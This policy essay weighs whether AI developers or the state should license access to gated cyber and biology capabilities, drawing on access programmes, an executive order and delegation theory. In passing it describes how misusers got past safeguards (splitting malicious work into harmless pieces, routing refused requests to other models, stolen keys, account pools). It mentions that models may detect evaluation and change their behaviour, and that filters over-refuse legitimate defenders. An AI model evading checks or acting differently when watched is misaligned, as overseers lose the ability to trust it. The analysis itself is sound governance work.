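# Who should license access to dangerous AI capabilities: developers' information and the state's capacity to decide

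## What an access licence decides and who grants it now

Gated access means offering an AI model, or one of its capabilities, only to vetted users. It spread in 2026, mainly in computer security and biology, where models became so capable that their developers stopped offering the full capability to every paying customer. An access licence is permission for a named person or organisation to use a gated capability, whether a company or a state grants it. The gatekeeper is whoever grants, refuses and withdraws these licences.

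Access decisions now rest mostly with frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability. Anthropic and OpenAI both run access programmes with application forms, tiers and grounds for removal, much as a licensing office would. The US government takes part in some of their decisions, and since June 2026 an executive order has also provided for a voluntary federal procedure. People disagree about who should decide, because the companies know more about their models and can act faster, while governments answer to the public but often lack technical staff.

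### Why developers gate some capabilities

Repairing a computer system and breaking into it take the same skills. A request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", an example from OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), may come from a programmer who means to patch them or from an intruder looking for a way in, and the wording doesn't show which. Mythos, Anthropic's line of models for security and biology work, illustrates what an intruder could gain. It wrote an exploit, a working attack, for a flaw in the core of Windows in 31 minutes, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). That flaw was already public, so the speed matters most to organisations that install patches late. Flaws that nobody has noticed are more serious, and Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that an early version, Mythos Preview, had found thousands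 of them, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

Biology has the same problem, because designing a protein that binds to a chosen target in the body is ordinary work in drug development, and many toxins also work by binding to a target. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on a test of this kind of design, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic has set its Fable models, which are on general sale, to block professional questions about biology and drug development, so they can refuse a chemist working on a cancer drug as well as someone trying to make a poison.

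A developer can restrict access to dangerous capabilities without building a separate model. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguard classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests or answers. When Anthropic grants an access licence, it mostly switches off some of these classifiers. OpenAI does this too, but it also trains versions of its models that refuse less.

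The filters block legitimate work as well as malicious use. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its general models block most cyber work, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that by August many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. Legitimate users without a licence therefore bear part of the burden of stopping malicious ones, and a slow or mistaken gatekeeper adds to that burden.

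### One hospital, three decisions

Licensing combines three decisions that require different knowledge. A hospital with a four-person security team, for example, might want to use Claude, Anthropic's AI system, to take apart a suspicious program it found on a computer in the radiology department.

Someone has already made the threshold decision that a capability is dangerous enough to restrict access to it. Anthropic made that decision for Mythos, announcing in April 2026, after its own tests, that it would not release Mythos Preview generally. The hospital notices the decision only when it gets in the way. The general models will review the hospital's code and sort its security alerts, but a classifier may stop them from analysing malware. A threshold decision affects every user at once, requires knowledge of what the model can do and what harm could follow, and comes up again with each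 new model.

At admission, the gatekeeper decides whether a particular applicant may use the capability. The hospital would apply for Defense Access, the lowest of the three tiers in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and the one the company considers right for most operators of critical infrastructure. An administrator files a single application for the whole organisation, with its legal name, address and registration number, proof of identity and a description of the team's work. The hospital itself attests that staff sign in with more than a password and that it replaces its API keys, the codes through which software connects to the model, at least every seven days. Anthropic tightens both conditions on 15 December 2026. It aims to answer applications within two days, and a refused applicant may try again after seven days.

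If the hospital also wanted to stage attacks on its own network, it would need the next tier up, Red Team Access. For this tier, Anthropic asks for background checks, evidence of an established security programme, advance authorisation for every test and some proof of the testers' skill, such as professional certificates. A team of four might well not meet these requirements. The hospital could hire a testing firm instead, but the firm would then need the licence, along with a further approval for work on clients' systems.

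The supervision decision comes after admission and recurs for as long as the licence lasts. The gatekeeper continues, limits or withdraws access based on the user's conduct. Anthropic by default keeps data on Mythos use for 30 days to monitor for misuse, and people review what the automated systems flag. The obvious case for withdrawal would be an intruder taking over a team member's account and probing a bank. It is more likely that the hospital would start running security checks for neighbouring clinics as a paid service without separate approval. That would break the terms, and Anthropic could remove the hospital from the programme. The company reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" when it sees activity that violates its policies.

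### The company programmes

Anthropic began by choosing who could use Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave the model to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June it extended the project to about 150 more (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Between April and July the partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). The figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic believes the true effect is at least five times larger. It is good evidence that vetted users can do a great deal with access, though the flaws they find still have to be fixed.

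Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic ran a verification programme that let security teams apply for looser safeguards on less capable models. On 6 October it merged the two, and organisations can now apply for access to Mythos instead of waiting for Anthropic to choose them. Glasswing members move into the top tier, Specialized Access, and need no new approval for current models. Anthropic and the US government jointly review all other applications to that tier. Anthropic has not stated in its terms who decides if they disagree.

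Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page, as published in October, gives the company's grounds for refusing access. These include the applicant's line of work and whether Anthropic can confirm who the applicant is. Anthropic also weighs the legal environment in which an organisation operates, including the risk that someone could compel the organisation to share its access, and is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Governments are used to making such judgements about foreign legal systems and security services.

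OpenAI aimed to admit more users. It opened Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and by April was expanding it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to *OpenAI Scales Verified Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for Defenders*, a third-party summary of the company's plans. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (April 2026) names Bank of America, Cloudflare and NVIDIA among the members. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to two public bodies for evaluation, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

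In August OpenAI divided the programme, by then called Daybreak, into a Blue and a Red tier. The tiers differ widely in how much help they give with advanced offensive work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of requests for such work, including getting round a login and chaining several exploits together. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests, and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red members may use, completed 95.0%. The test doesn't measure how well Blue serves everyday defence, because OpenAI built it from requests that Blue is meant to block.

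| Tier | Who may apply | What it opens | What the company looks at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Incident response, malware analysis, checking of vulnerabilities | Identity, description of the work, basic account security |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Also proof of expertise, background checks, control over devices; target of two weeks, now running longer |
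| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Attack tests on power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers | Also an in-depth review with the US government; no target time |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations, governments | Malware analysis, incident response, checking of patches | Identity, intended use, risk; a physical security key for individuals |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses and other enterprises | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development, specialised cyber models | Separate approval and stronger verification; a further approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

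A licence does not automatically carry over to the next model. OpenAI gives Blue members reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol but keeps the standard safeguards for them on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Conditions can also change after admission. OpenAI gave existing individual members until 1 October 2026 to adopt a physical security key or lose their access. It states that no purchase or contract guarantees admission. Organisations that fill in the form *Request Daybreak Access* must agree to answer further questions both before and after admission.

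OpenAI has a separate model for the life sciences, GPT-Rosalind, and looks more at the institution than at the individual researcher. OpenAI's *Request access* form requires an applicant to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, name a person accountable for safety and restrict use to staff with an approved need. The person who submits the form also goes through a government ID check. Academic labs at US universities and companies with a business agreement may apply, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers a lighter tier to vetted organisations that need only the company's general models. Anthropic runs a Life Sciences Verification Program for Mythos 5.2.

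### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 covers only the cyber capabilities of frontier models, not their biological capabilities.

The section first directs federal agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process and set the level of cyber capability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, makes that determination after consulting other officials. Covered status does not by itself require a developer to restrict access.

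The steps that follow are voluntary. The agencies had 60 days to design a framework for them, which the government has not published. Under this framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners, the organisations that receive it early. Because this period comes before early access, it may end well before any public release. The developer and the government can also select the trusted partners together. Section 3 has no procedure for supervising those partners once they have access, though Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

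Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 may be read as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This limits only what agencies may derive from Section 3. Section 5 preserves their powers under other laws, including the export controls that led to the suspension of two Anthropic models later that June. The order also gives nobody a right to sue under it, so an organisation that was not selected as a trusted partner could not use it to go to court.

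Section 2 of the order directs the Department of Homeland Security to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The imagined hospital could get help with access under this section, but it would still need the developer's permission.

The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), identified three weaknesses in a voluntary scheme. A major developer may decline to take part, the agencies may set the criteria too narrowly, or the review may be too short to find the risks.

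### Approving a model and licensing its users

Public debate often uses "licensing" to mean both approval of a model's release and permission for a particular user. A regulator would approve or refuse each model once, as a transport authority approves a type of car. User permits are more like driving licences, which somebody has to grant thousands of times and sometimes take away. Section 3(c) disclaims mandatory approval of models but does not mention permits for users.

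Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 show why approving a release differs from vetting users. The public product, Fable, and the gated one, Mythos, are the same model, so a regulator that approved the model would not have decided who may use it with the filters off. A state could also vet every Mythos user without delaying a release. The objection that government licensing would delay new models therefore applies to release approval, not to state vetting of users. The two are linked at the threshold decision, because finding a model too capable for general sale also creates the need to choose its users.

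### Developers or the state

People who want to leave access licences with developers argue that developers know more than a public gatekeeper would and can act faster. A developer has trained the model, tested it before anyone else and built the classifiers that a licence relaxes. It holds usage data, the records of what users ask and what the model answers, linked to account details, so it can notice when a hospital's account starts to behave like an attacker's. It also learns early about jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block. Some of what its staff know is skill they gain by doing the work and could not write down for an official. A company can approve a defender in days and cut off a suspect account without waiting for a formal procedure. On this argument, a public gatekeeper would decide later and with worse information, and hospitals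 would wait for licences while attackers, who don't apply for them, continued to work. Developers also have their own reasons to be careful, since a disaster traced to one of their licences could ruin them.

Supporters of state licensing argue first that the public would bear the harm. If a wrongly admitted user brings down a power grid, the losses fall on households that never accepted the company's terms and had no say in who was admitted. The company earns money from the customers it lets in, and its own losses from a disaster may be far smaller than the public's. Company licensing also lacks accountability, the duty to give reasons for a decision to people who can challenge, correct or punish it. Legislatures and courts can hold an agency to that duty, whereas a company acting in its sole discretion owes little to a hospital it refuses. Governments also know things that developers do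 not, such as what their intelligence services have learned about an applicant, and a single public body could notice when an applicant refused by one company applied to another. Supporters accept that agencies are short of engineers and conclude that the state should hire them.

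## What developers know and what governments know

Developers and governments each have an information advantage, meaning knowledge relevant to a decision that the other lacks. How useful that knowledge is depends on the decision. For example, knowing that a model can write exploits is essential for deciding whether to restrict access to it, but it helps very little in checking whether an applicant that claims to be a hospital is one.

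### Tests before release

A frontier developer can test a model with its safeguards off before anyone outside the company uses it. A test of the public version measures the model and its filters together. If Fable refuses to write an exploit, an outside tester cannot tell from the refusal whether the underlying model could have written it. Refusals can make a very large difference to test results, as they did between OpenAI's general and cyber models when the company tested them on offensive requests.

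These results come before any other evidence. They matter most for the threshold decision, because they indicate what a malicious user could do if the safeguards failed. They are of little use for admission decisions, except to suggest how strict the vetting should be.

A developer can also share this advantage. Anthropic works with government bodies and private companies when it tests how much a model would help someone cause cyber, chemical, biological or nuclear harm. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to CAISI and UK AISI so they could examine its safeguards as well as its capabilities. A public body with the same model, enough computing power and skilled testers can repeat a developer's measurements.

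Even full access to a model can leave it unclear whether the model is dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), evaluations clearly placed its 2025 models Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 below the level at which they could meaningfully help a skilled person with dangerous biology. The company can no longer give that assurance for its newer models, so it tightened the safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic knew more about these models than anyone else but still had to choose how much uncertainty to accept, a choice that officials with the same test results could also make.

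### Usage data and classifier alerts

Usage data show a developer what customers want from a model and how their projects develop over weeks. Anthropic's report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. The group hid its purpose and spread the work over many sessions. It test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Governments and United Nations panels have traditionally reconstructed such programmes from recovered hardware and public sources, which would have revealed little of this until much later.

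Model developers can also detect influence campaigns earlier than social media companies. A social media company usually sees the fake articles once they are circulating, while a model developer may see someone planning the campaign and choosing its targets.

Safeguard classifiers work quickly because they act during the exchange itself. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier stopped a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research aimed to alter how chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spreads and evades immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute. That combination prompted an investigation, which uncovered a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The classifier had flagged one document almost instantly, but finding the network behind it took account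 records, investigators and time.

Both sources have gaps. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian spyware author, who got further by splitting the work into small, harmless-looking pieces. A Russian procurement manager who was evading European trade controls asked for price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches, each of them ordinary on its own. In two cases of toxin research, the biology classifier let most of the work through. Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from recreating known weapons, but these researchers were working on new compounds that might become medicines or poisons.

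Anthropic concludes from such cases that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities. It runs such programmes, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The cases do support the narrower point that the text of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose.

Contracts can also limit what a developer sees. Some customers have zero data retention, which means the developer does not keep the content of their exchanges. The chikungunya platform used such a service to hide what its users were asking. Anthropic keeps Mythos data for 30 days by default, which is important for supervision because the company would otherwise have little information with which to investigate the alerts it receives.

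Usage data and alerts are the best evidence a gatekeeper can have for supervision. They help with admission only if the applicant is already a customer, and with the threshold decision when they expose a use that the tests missed. But almost all the published evidence comes from models with lighter safeguards. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in the period, apart from one case of illicit distillation, the unauthorised use of one model's answers to train another. That could be because vetting was good and filters were strict, or because nobody noticed the misuse.

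### Links between accounts

A ban achieves little if the same person can open another account the next day, so developers look for signs that accounts belong together, such as shared network addresses and identical instructions. A man in rural Bangladesh who produced fake political news rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Anthropic found that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI was passing its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts.

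Links take longer to find than single suspicious requests, because the pattern has to build up first. They help with supervision and also with admission, where they can expose an applicant the gatekeeper has already removed under another name. Finding them doesn't keep a determined operator out for long. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform in May 2026, the operator was back within days. When Anthropic closed one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that the Chinese company Alibaba was using for distillation, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

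In a much graver case, OpenAI failed to connect two accounts held by the same person. In June 2025 it banned the ChatGPT account of a user who, the following February, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had not told the police about the account because it saw no credible or imminent planning, according to rdnewsNOW's *OpenAI safety reps summoned to Ottawa after B.C. mass shooting, minister says* (2026). She had opened a second account despite the ban, and OpenAI discovered it only after the police announced her name, as paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports. The case bears on licensing, although it did not involve a gated capability, because OpenAI held the records and the police supplied the name that connected them. OpenAI has since told the Canadian government that it would refer such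 an account to the police under its revised criteria.

Account data can also point to the wrong person, because an intruder who steals an API key looks like its owner. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who attacked political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys. In another case, criminals used one victim's key for about three weeks. If that victim had been the hospital with a Defense Access licence, the criminals would also have had the hospital's reduced safeguards. The rule that licence holders replace their keys every seven days would have shortened the criminals' access, unless they were still inside the hospital's network and could steal the new key too.

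Anthropic reports that groups of attackers have sought out restricted models through AI suppliers, evaluators and trusted access programmes. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days in an unsuccessful attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model. A gatekeeper therefore has to know both who an applicant is and how well it protects its systems.

### Bans, campaigns and outside tips

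The enforcement totals that developers publish are large, but they are a poor measure of danger. Anthropic reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 and 1.45 million in the second (Anthropic, 2025, 2026), then 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). These totals cover every kind of violation, including use from countries that Anthropic does not serve, and one operator may hold thousands of accounts.

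The appeal figures are only slightly more informative. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, about 3% of the appeals. This 3% is not the error rate for bans, because most banned users never appealed and the company reviewed its own decisions.

Developers describe far fewer cases in any detail. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those with enough detail for a thorough assessment. Of these, 67.3% had used AI to write malware, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Because developers select these cases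 from the attackers they caught, the cases show how those attackers behaved but not how many others went unnoticed.

Time to detection would be the most useful number for comparing gatekeepers, but developers seldom give it. Anthropic's report more often gives a campaign's length or scale. Anthropic counted 151 million exchanges in Alibaba's distillation campaign between May and July 2026. A bird flu researcher in a country Anthropic doesn't serve exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. One of the few dated detections involves a French advertising agency that registered about 70 fake news sites in mid-2025. Anthropic noticed the coordination on 11 September, when the sites published near-identical articles within three minutes of each other.

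Those periods are long compared with the attacks. Some of the break-ins that Anthropic describes took two or three hours from first access to mass data theft. A developer that discovers a campaign after three weeks can still stop the next theft, but many earlier victims will have lost their data.

Outsiders sometimes notice misuse before the developer does. A hacker used Claude for about a month between December 2025 and January 2026 to steal 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government agencies, according to research by the Israeli company Gambit Security, reported in Claims Journal (2026). Gambit's researchers found the hacker's conversations with Claude in publicly available material, and Anthropic then investigated and banned the accounts. Claude had warned during the conversations that instructions to delete logs were "red flags", so the evidence was on Anthropic's servers during the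 theft. Gambit published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding. Some of the Mexican bodies it named deny a breach or say they found none, but Anthropic did not dispute that Claude had helped.

The same happens with influence campaigns. Anthropic learned of two of the nine campaigns in its report from outsiders. The research project All Eyes on Wagner alerted it to a Russian operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI alerted it to an operation in Kenya. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation of a Cambodian scam operation that began with a lead from WhatsApp. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists intelligence partners and open sources alongside the company's own detection tools. Developers hold the most data on misuse, but they often need outside leads to know where to look in it.

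### Staff experience and what a developer can hand over

People have to interpret the alerts. Anthropic has a dedicated team that investigates serious misuse (Anthropic, 2025), and its members learn which oddities matter. The classifier had already blocked the chikungunya request, for example, but a reviewer had to decide that a scientific grant application with a military address deserved more attention. Investigators build up this experience over months and years, but can then apply it within minutes. It is relevant to all three decisions, and most of all to supervision, where the cases are new and the signals weak.

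Whether a public gatekeeper could acquire a developer's knowledge depends on the form of that knowledge. Much of it is in documents, such as test reports, descriptions of safeguards, licence applications and records of refusals. A company can hand these over easily, and an official with the right training can read them. They contain most of the information required for the threshold decision and much of what is required for admission, though a test report goes out of date when the developer changes the model or somebody finds a new jailbreak.

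*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) gives an example from criminal justice of a problem that disclosure could solve. Some American courts use COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The obstacle to assessing it is legal, because its method is a trade secret. The program is a fairly simple statistical model, and any reviewer with statistical training could assess it if the owner disclosed it.

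Usage data, by contrast, form a continuous flow. A company can copy them, but the recipient needs secure storage, software to search them and people on duty to respond. Volume is a difficulty, since Alibaba's campaign alone produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day at its peak. So is privacy, because most of the people in a complete copy have done nothing wrong. The US government can already demand data on particular accounts, and Anthropic reports between 0 and 99 national security demands for 2024. Such demands help an official who already suspects someone, but not one who is looking for a pattern nobody has noticed. Laws that require developers to report could give governments more information, within limits.

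The reviewer's skill in the chikungunya case is tacit knowledge, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi described by observing that we can know more than we can tell. A company could write down its rules for escalating a case and still leave out much of what makes its investigators good at the job. To gain that skill, a government would have to hire such people or have its own staff work beside them long enough to learn. Tacit knowledge is therefore slow to transfer, but it can leave a company when staff change jobs.

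Developers keep learning more by running access programmes. OpenAI expects the members of its cyber programme to help it learn from real-world use and improve its safety systems. Part of a developer's information advantage therefore comes from already deciding who gets access, and a state that granted licences would gain some of the same experience.

### Does Hayek's argument apply?

The best-known argument for leaving decisions with the people who have the knowledge is in the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. Hayek opposed central economic planning because a planner would need facts that nobody has ever held in one place. A ministry can collect scientific knowledge, because experts can write it down, but an economy also depends on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". Hayek's examples include the shipper who makes a living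 by filling steamers that would otherwise sail half empty, and the estate agent who knows of opportunities that will soon be gone.

Hayek argued that statistics cannot give a central authority this knowledge, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may determine the right decision. Circumstances also change constantly, so he concluded that the person on the spot should decide. That person still needs some information about the wider economy, which prices provide. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it without having to know why it is scarce.

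Developers seem better placed to license access because they are close to the model and its users. A regulator who received only a monthly summary would not see the details that make a case suspicious. An account used to analyse malware for a hospital may look the same in a table of totals as one used to write it for a gang.

But Hayek was writing about knowledge scattered among many people, and a frontier developer holds its usage data in one place. Its engineers can search millions of conversations, and the company can give copies of the records to others. In this respect the developer resembles Hayek's central planner more than his shipper. Like the planner, it also lacks local knowledge. Anthropic can see that the hospital's account is scanning a network, but only the hospital and its neighbours know whether the clinic next door agreed to the scan. If anyone here is Hayek's person on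 the spot, it is the hospital's security team.

The other half of his argument, about prices, applies even less well here. The price a customer will pay for access shows how much the customer values it, and an extortionist may value it more than a clinic does. The price does not reflect harm to third parties, because they are not part of the sale.

Hayek also mentioned a halfway house between central planning and competition, which is to delegate planning to organised industries, or monopolies. He remarked that few people like it when they see it. Licensing by a handful of AI companies comes close to this. His essay gives good reasons to keep investigators near the data and to ask applicants about their own circumstances, but much weaker reasons to give the developer the final say.

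### What governments know

A developer works out who is behind an account from what the user types, where the connection comes from and what is publicly known. This can reveal a lot, because people confide in chatbots. Iranian propagandists who used foreign phone numbers to hide their location named their institutions and roles in conversation with Claude. But these clues do not always show who the user works for. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of accounts whose vocabulary suggested a connection with China's public security system, but the company could not establish which institution the operators worked for. Anthropic judged, with only low confidence, that a man or team tracking Uyghurs in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security.

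Intelligence services can intercept communications, recruit informants and exchange findings with allies. They may know that a respectable-looking security company is a front, which is the most important information for an admission decision and the least likely to appear on an application form. They may also know which capabilities a hostile group is looking for, which helps with the threshold decision. Outsiders cannot easily check how good this knowledge is, because the services keep it secret.

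Knowledge about nuclear weapons is the clearest example of what a company cannot learn on its own. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment. It then gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the contents with company staff. Anthropic used the list to build a safeguard classifier, which the partners announced in August 2025, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

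The NNSA could not share its secrets with Anthropic, and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations with the NNSA, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that they used more than 300. The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries, flagged no harmless ones and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

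Those percentages imply that nearly three-quarters of the roughly 300 test prompts were dangerous, which leaves about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would have about a 45% chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. In real traffic, harmless conversations vastly outnumber dangerous ones, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

The classifier produced some false positives once Anthropic ran it on a share of its traffic. It flagged people who were only discussing news from the Middle East, and a second system that reviews flagged conversations together identified the mistake. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic considers the classifier's real-world performance good but gives no error rate.

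The NNSA passed on a description of danger without revealing the secrets behind it, and it never needed to read users' conversations. Admission could work similarly if an intelligence service warned a gatekeeper about an applicant without giving its reasons. But the gatekeeper would then have to refuse the applicant on grounds that neither of them could check.

Governments can also check identity more easily than developers can. They issue passports, register companies and keep criminal records, and companies depend on these records whenever they check an applicant. In the United States, a private company generally needs specific legal authority to have the FBI's criminal history files searched, and otherwise relies on commercial firms that collect court records. A state gatekeeper could check the government's records directly. These records are most useful for deciding whom to admit. Checking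 them would stop an impostor who had invented a hospital, but a real hospital employee with no convictions would pass even if he meant to sell his access.

Governments could also see misuse that is spread across competing developers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. According to Claims Journal, the hacker in Mexico turned to ChatGPT when Claude could not help him. Gambit says ChatGPT gave him further help, while OpenAI says its tools refused. The chikungunya platform automatically sent a competitor's more permissive model the requests that Claude would refuse. Neither developer sees the whole pattern in such a case, because one sees only a refusal and the other only an isolated question about biology.

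For now, a public body's wider view is mostly a potential advantage. Companies hold the records of refusals, bans and suspicious requests, and they pass leads to each other when they choose to. A public body would have the wider view only if every developer sent it compatible records.

### What neither side knows well

A developer can see little of what happens to an answer after the user copies it. Anthropic says that it cannot observe an influence operation once the operation goes live, and that it then relies on public reporting and data from other platforms. Withdrawing access stops further help but does not undo help already given. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to design a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned him, but the ban did not affect the finished system, which runs on local models. The Yemeni group had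 also built simulation tools that work without Claude.

Governments have a better chance than developers of seeing the damage, through police reports, intelligence and the victims themselves. But they often can't tell that an AI model was involved, and victims may not know that anyone has broken in. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach in the months when Gambit believes the hacker was inside. It is also unclear what, if anything, the hacker did with the government identities he collected. Few cases allow anyone to measure the harm from a licence, because that requires matching a developer's logs with victims' reports and then estimating what the attacker could have done without the model.

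Intentions are just as hard to establish. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Those researchers would have honestly given the wrong purpose on an application form, and neither a background check nor a review of their questions would have corrected the error.

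No one fully understands the models, either. Rost cites evidence that recent ones detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, and argues that full access to a model's internal parameters and training logs does not solve the problem. If so, a developer that hands over everything it has still can't give an official a reliable prediction of how the model will behave. Rost compares six oversight arrangements using his own ratings and hypothesises that disclosure helps less as systems become more capable. Developers and governments therefore face the same margin of error in threshold decisions, and reducing it requires better science rather than a different decision-maker.

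The facts needed for each decision are therefore spread across both sides, and the developer's lead is largest in supervision.

| Decision | Mainly with the developer | Mainly with the government | Poorly known to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold: is the capability dangerous enough to gate? | Results of tests without safeguards; new jailbreaks; early signs of misuse | Classified weapons knowledge; intelligence on what hostile groups want | How much harm the capability would add; whether a model behaves in use as it does in tests |
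| Admission: may this applicant use it? | The applicant's record as a customer; links to banned accounts | Identity and criminal records; intelligence on front organisations; potentially, refusals by other developers | The applicant's real intentions; whether clients have agreed to the work |
| Supervision: should access continue? | Usage data; classifier alerts; links between accounts; investigators' experience | Crime reports from victims; intelligence on stolen access; potentially, activity across developers | What users do with answers elsewhere; misuse that triggers no alert |

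## When better information justifies the power to decide

A developer can use what it knows to make better decisions for the public, or decisions that suit the company. In what economists call the delegation problem, a principal, the party with authority, has to choose whether to leave a decision to an agent who is better informed but wants something slightly different. Bengt Holmström gave the problem its standard form in the late 1970s in *On The Theory of Delegation*, and *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) applied the theory to a regulator facing a better-informed monopolist. In access policy, the state is the principal, the developer is the agent, and the decision is how open access to a dangerous capability should be.

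### A simple model of access

Suppose the openness of an access policy is a number from 0 to 1. 0 is the strictest policy that could be best for the public, perhaps access for a few vetted organisations, and 1 is the most open policy that could be best, perhaps access for anyone who proves their identity. The best level, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere in this range, and only the developer knows it.

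If the gatekeeper sets access at level y and the level best for the public is θ, the public loses (y − θ)². Because the error is squared, an error of 0.2 causes four times the loss of an error of 0.1, and the loss is the same whether access is too open or too strict by a given amount. The developer prefers the level θ + b, where b is its bias. With a bias of 0.2, a developer that knows θ is 0.5 would choose 0.7.

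A state that knows nothing about θ does best by choosing the middle, 0.5. Its average loss is then the variance of θ, 1/12, or about 0.083. A developer who is free to choose always misses θ by exactly b, so the public loses b². Full delegation is therefore better when b² is less than 1/12, or when the bias b is below about 0.289.

That figure is also the standard deviation of θ, the usual measure of the state's uncertainty. Better information justifies the power to decide only when the developer's bias is smaller than that uncertainty. Even a fully informed developer should not decide if its goals are very different from what the public needs, but a fairly biased developer should decide if the state is uncertain enough.

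### Why asking the developer is not enough

The state could keep the decision and ask the developer for advice. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that when an adviser is biased and nobody can check the advice, the adviser reveals only a range in which the truth lies. Precise advice wouldn't be credible, because a developer that wants 0.2 more openness than the state does would report a θ that is 0.2 too high.

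In the simplest case, the developer reports either "low" or "high", and the state sets the level at the middle of the range implied by the report. If t is the dividing line, the two levels are t/2 and (1 + t)/2. When θ is exactly t, the developer must be indifferent between the two reports, so its favourite level, t + b, must lie halfway between the two levels. This gives t = 1/2 − 2b. With a bias of 0.2, t is 0.1, so the developer reports "high" nine times out of ten and the state learns very little.

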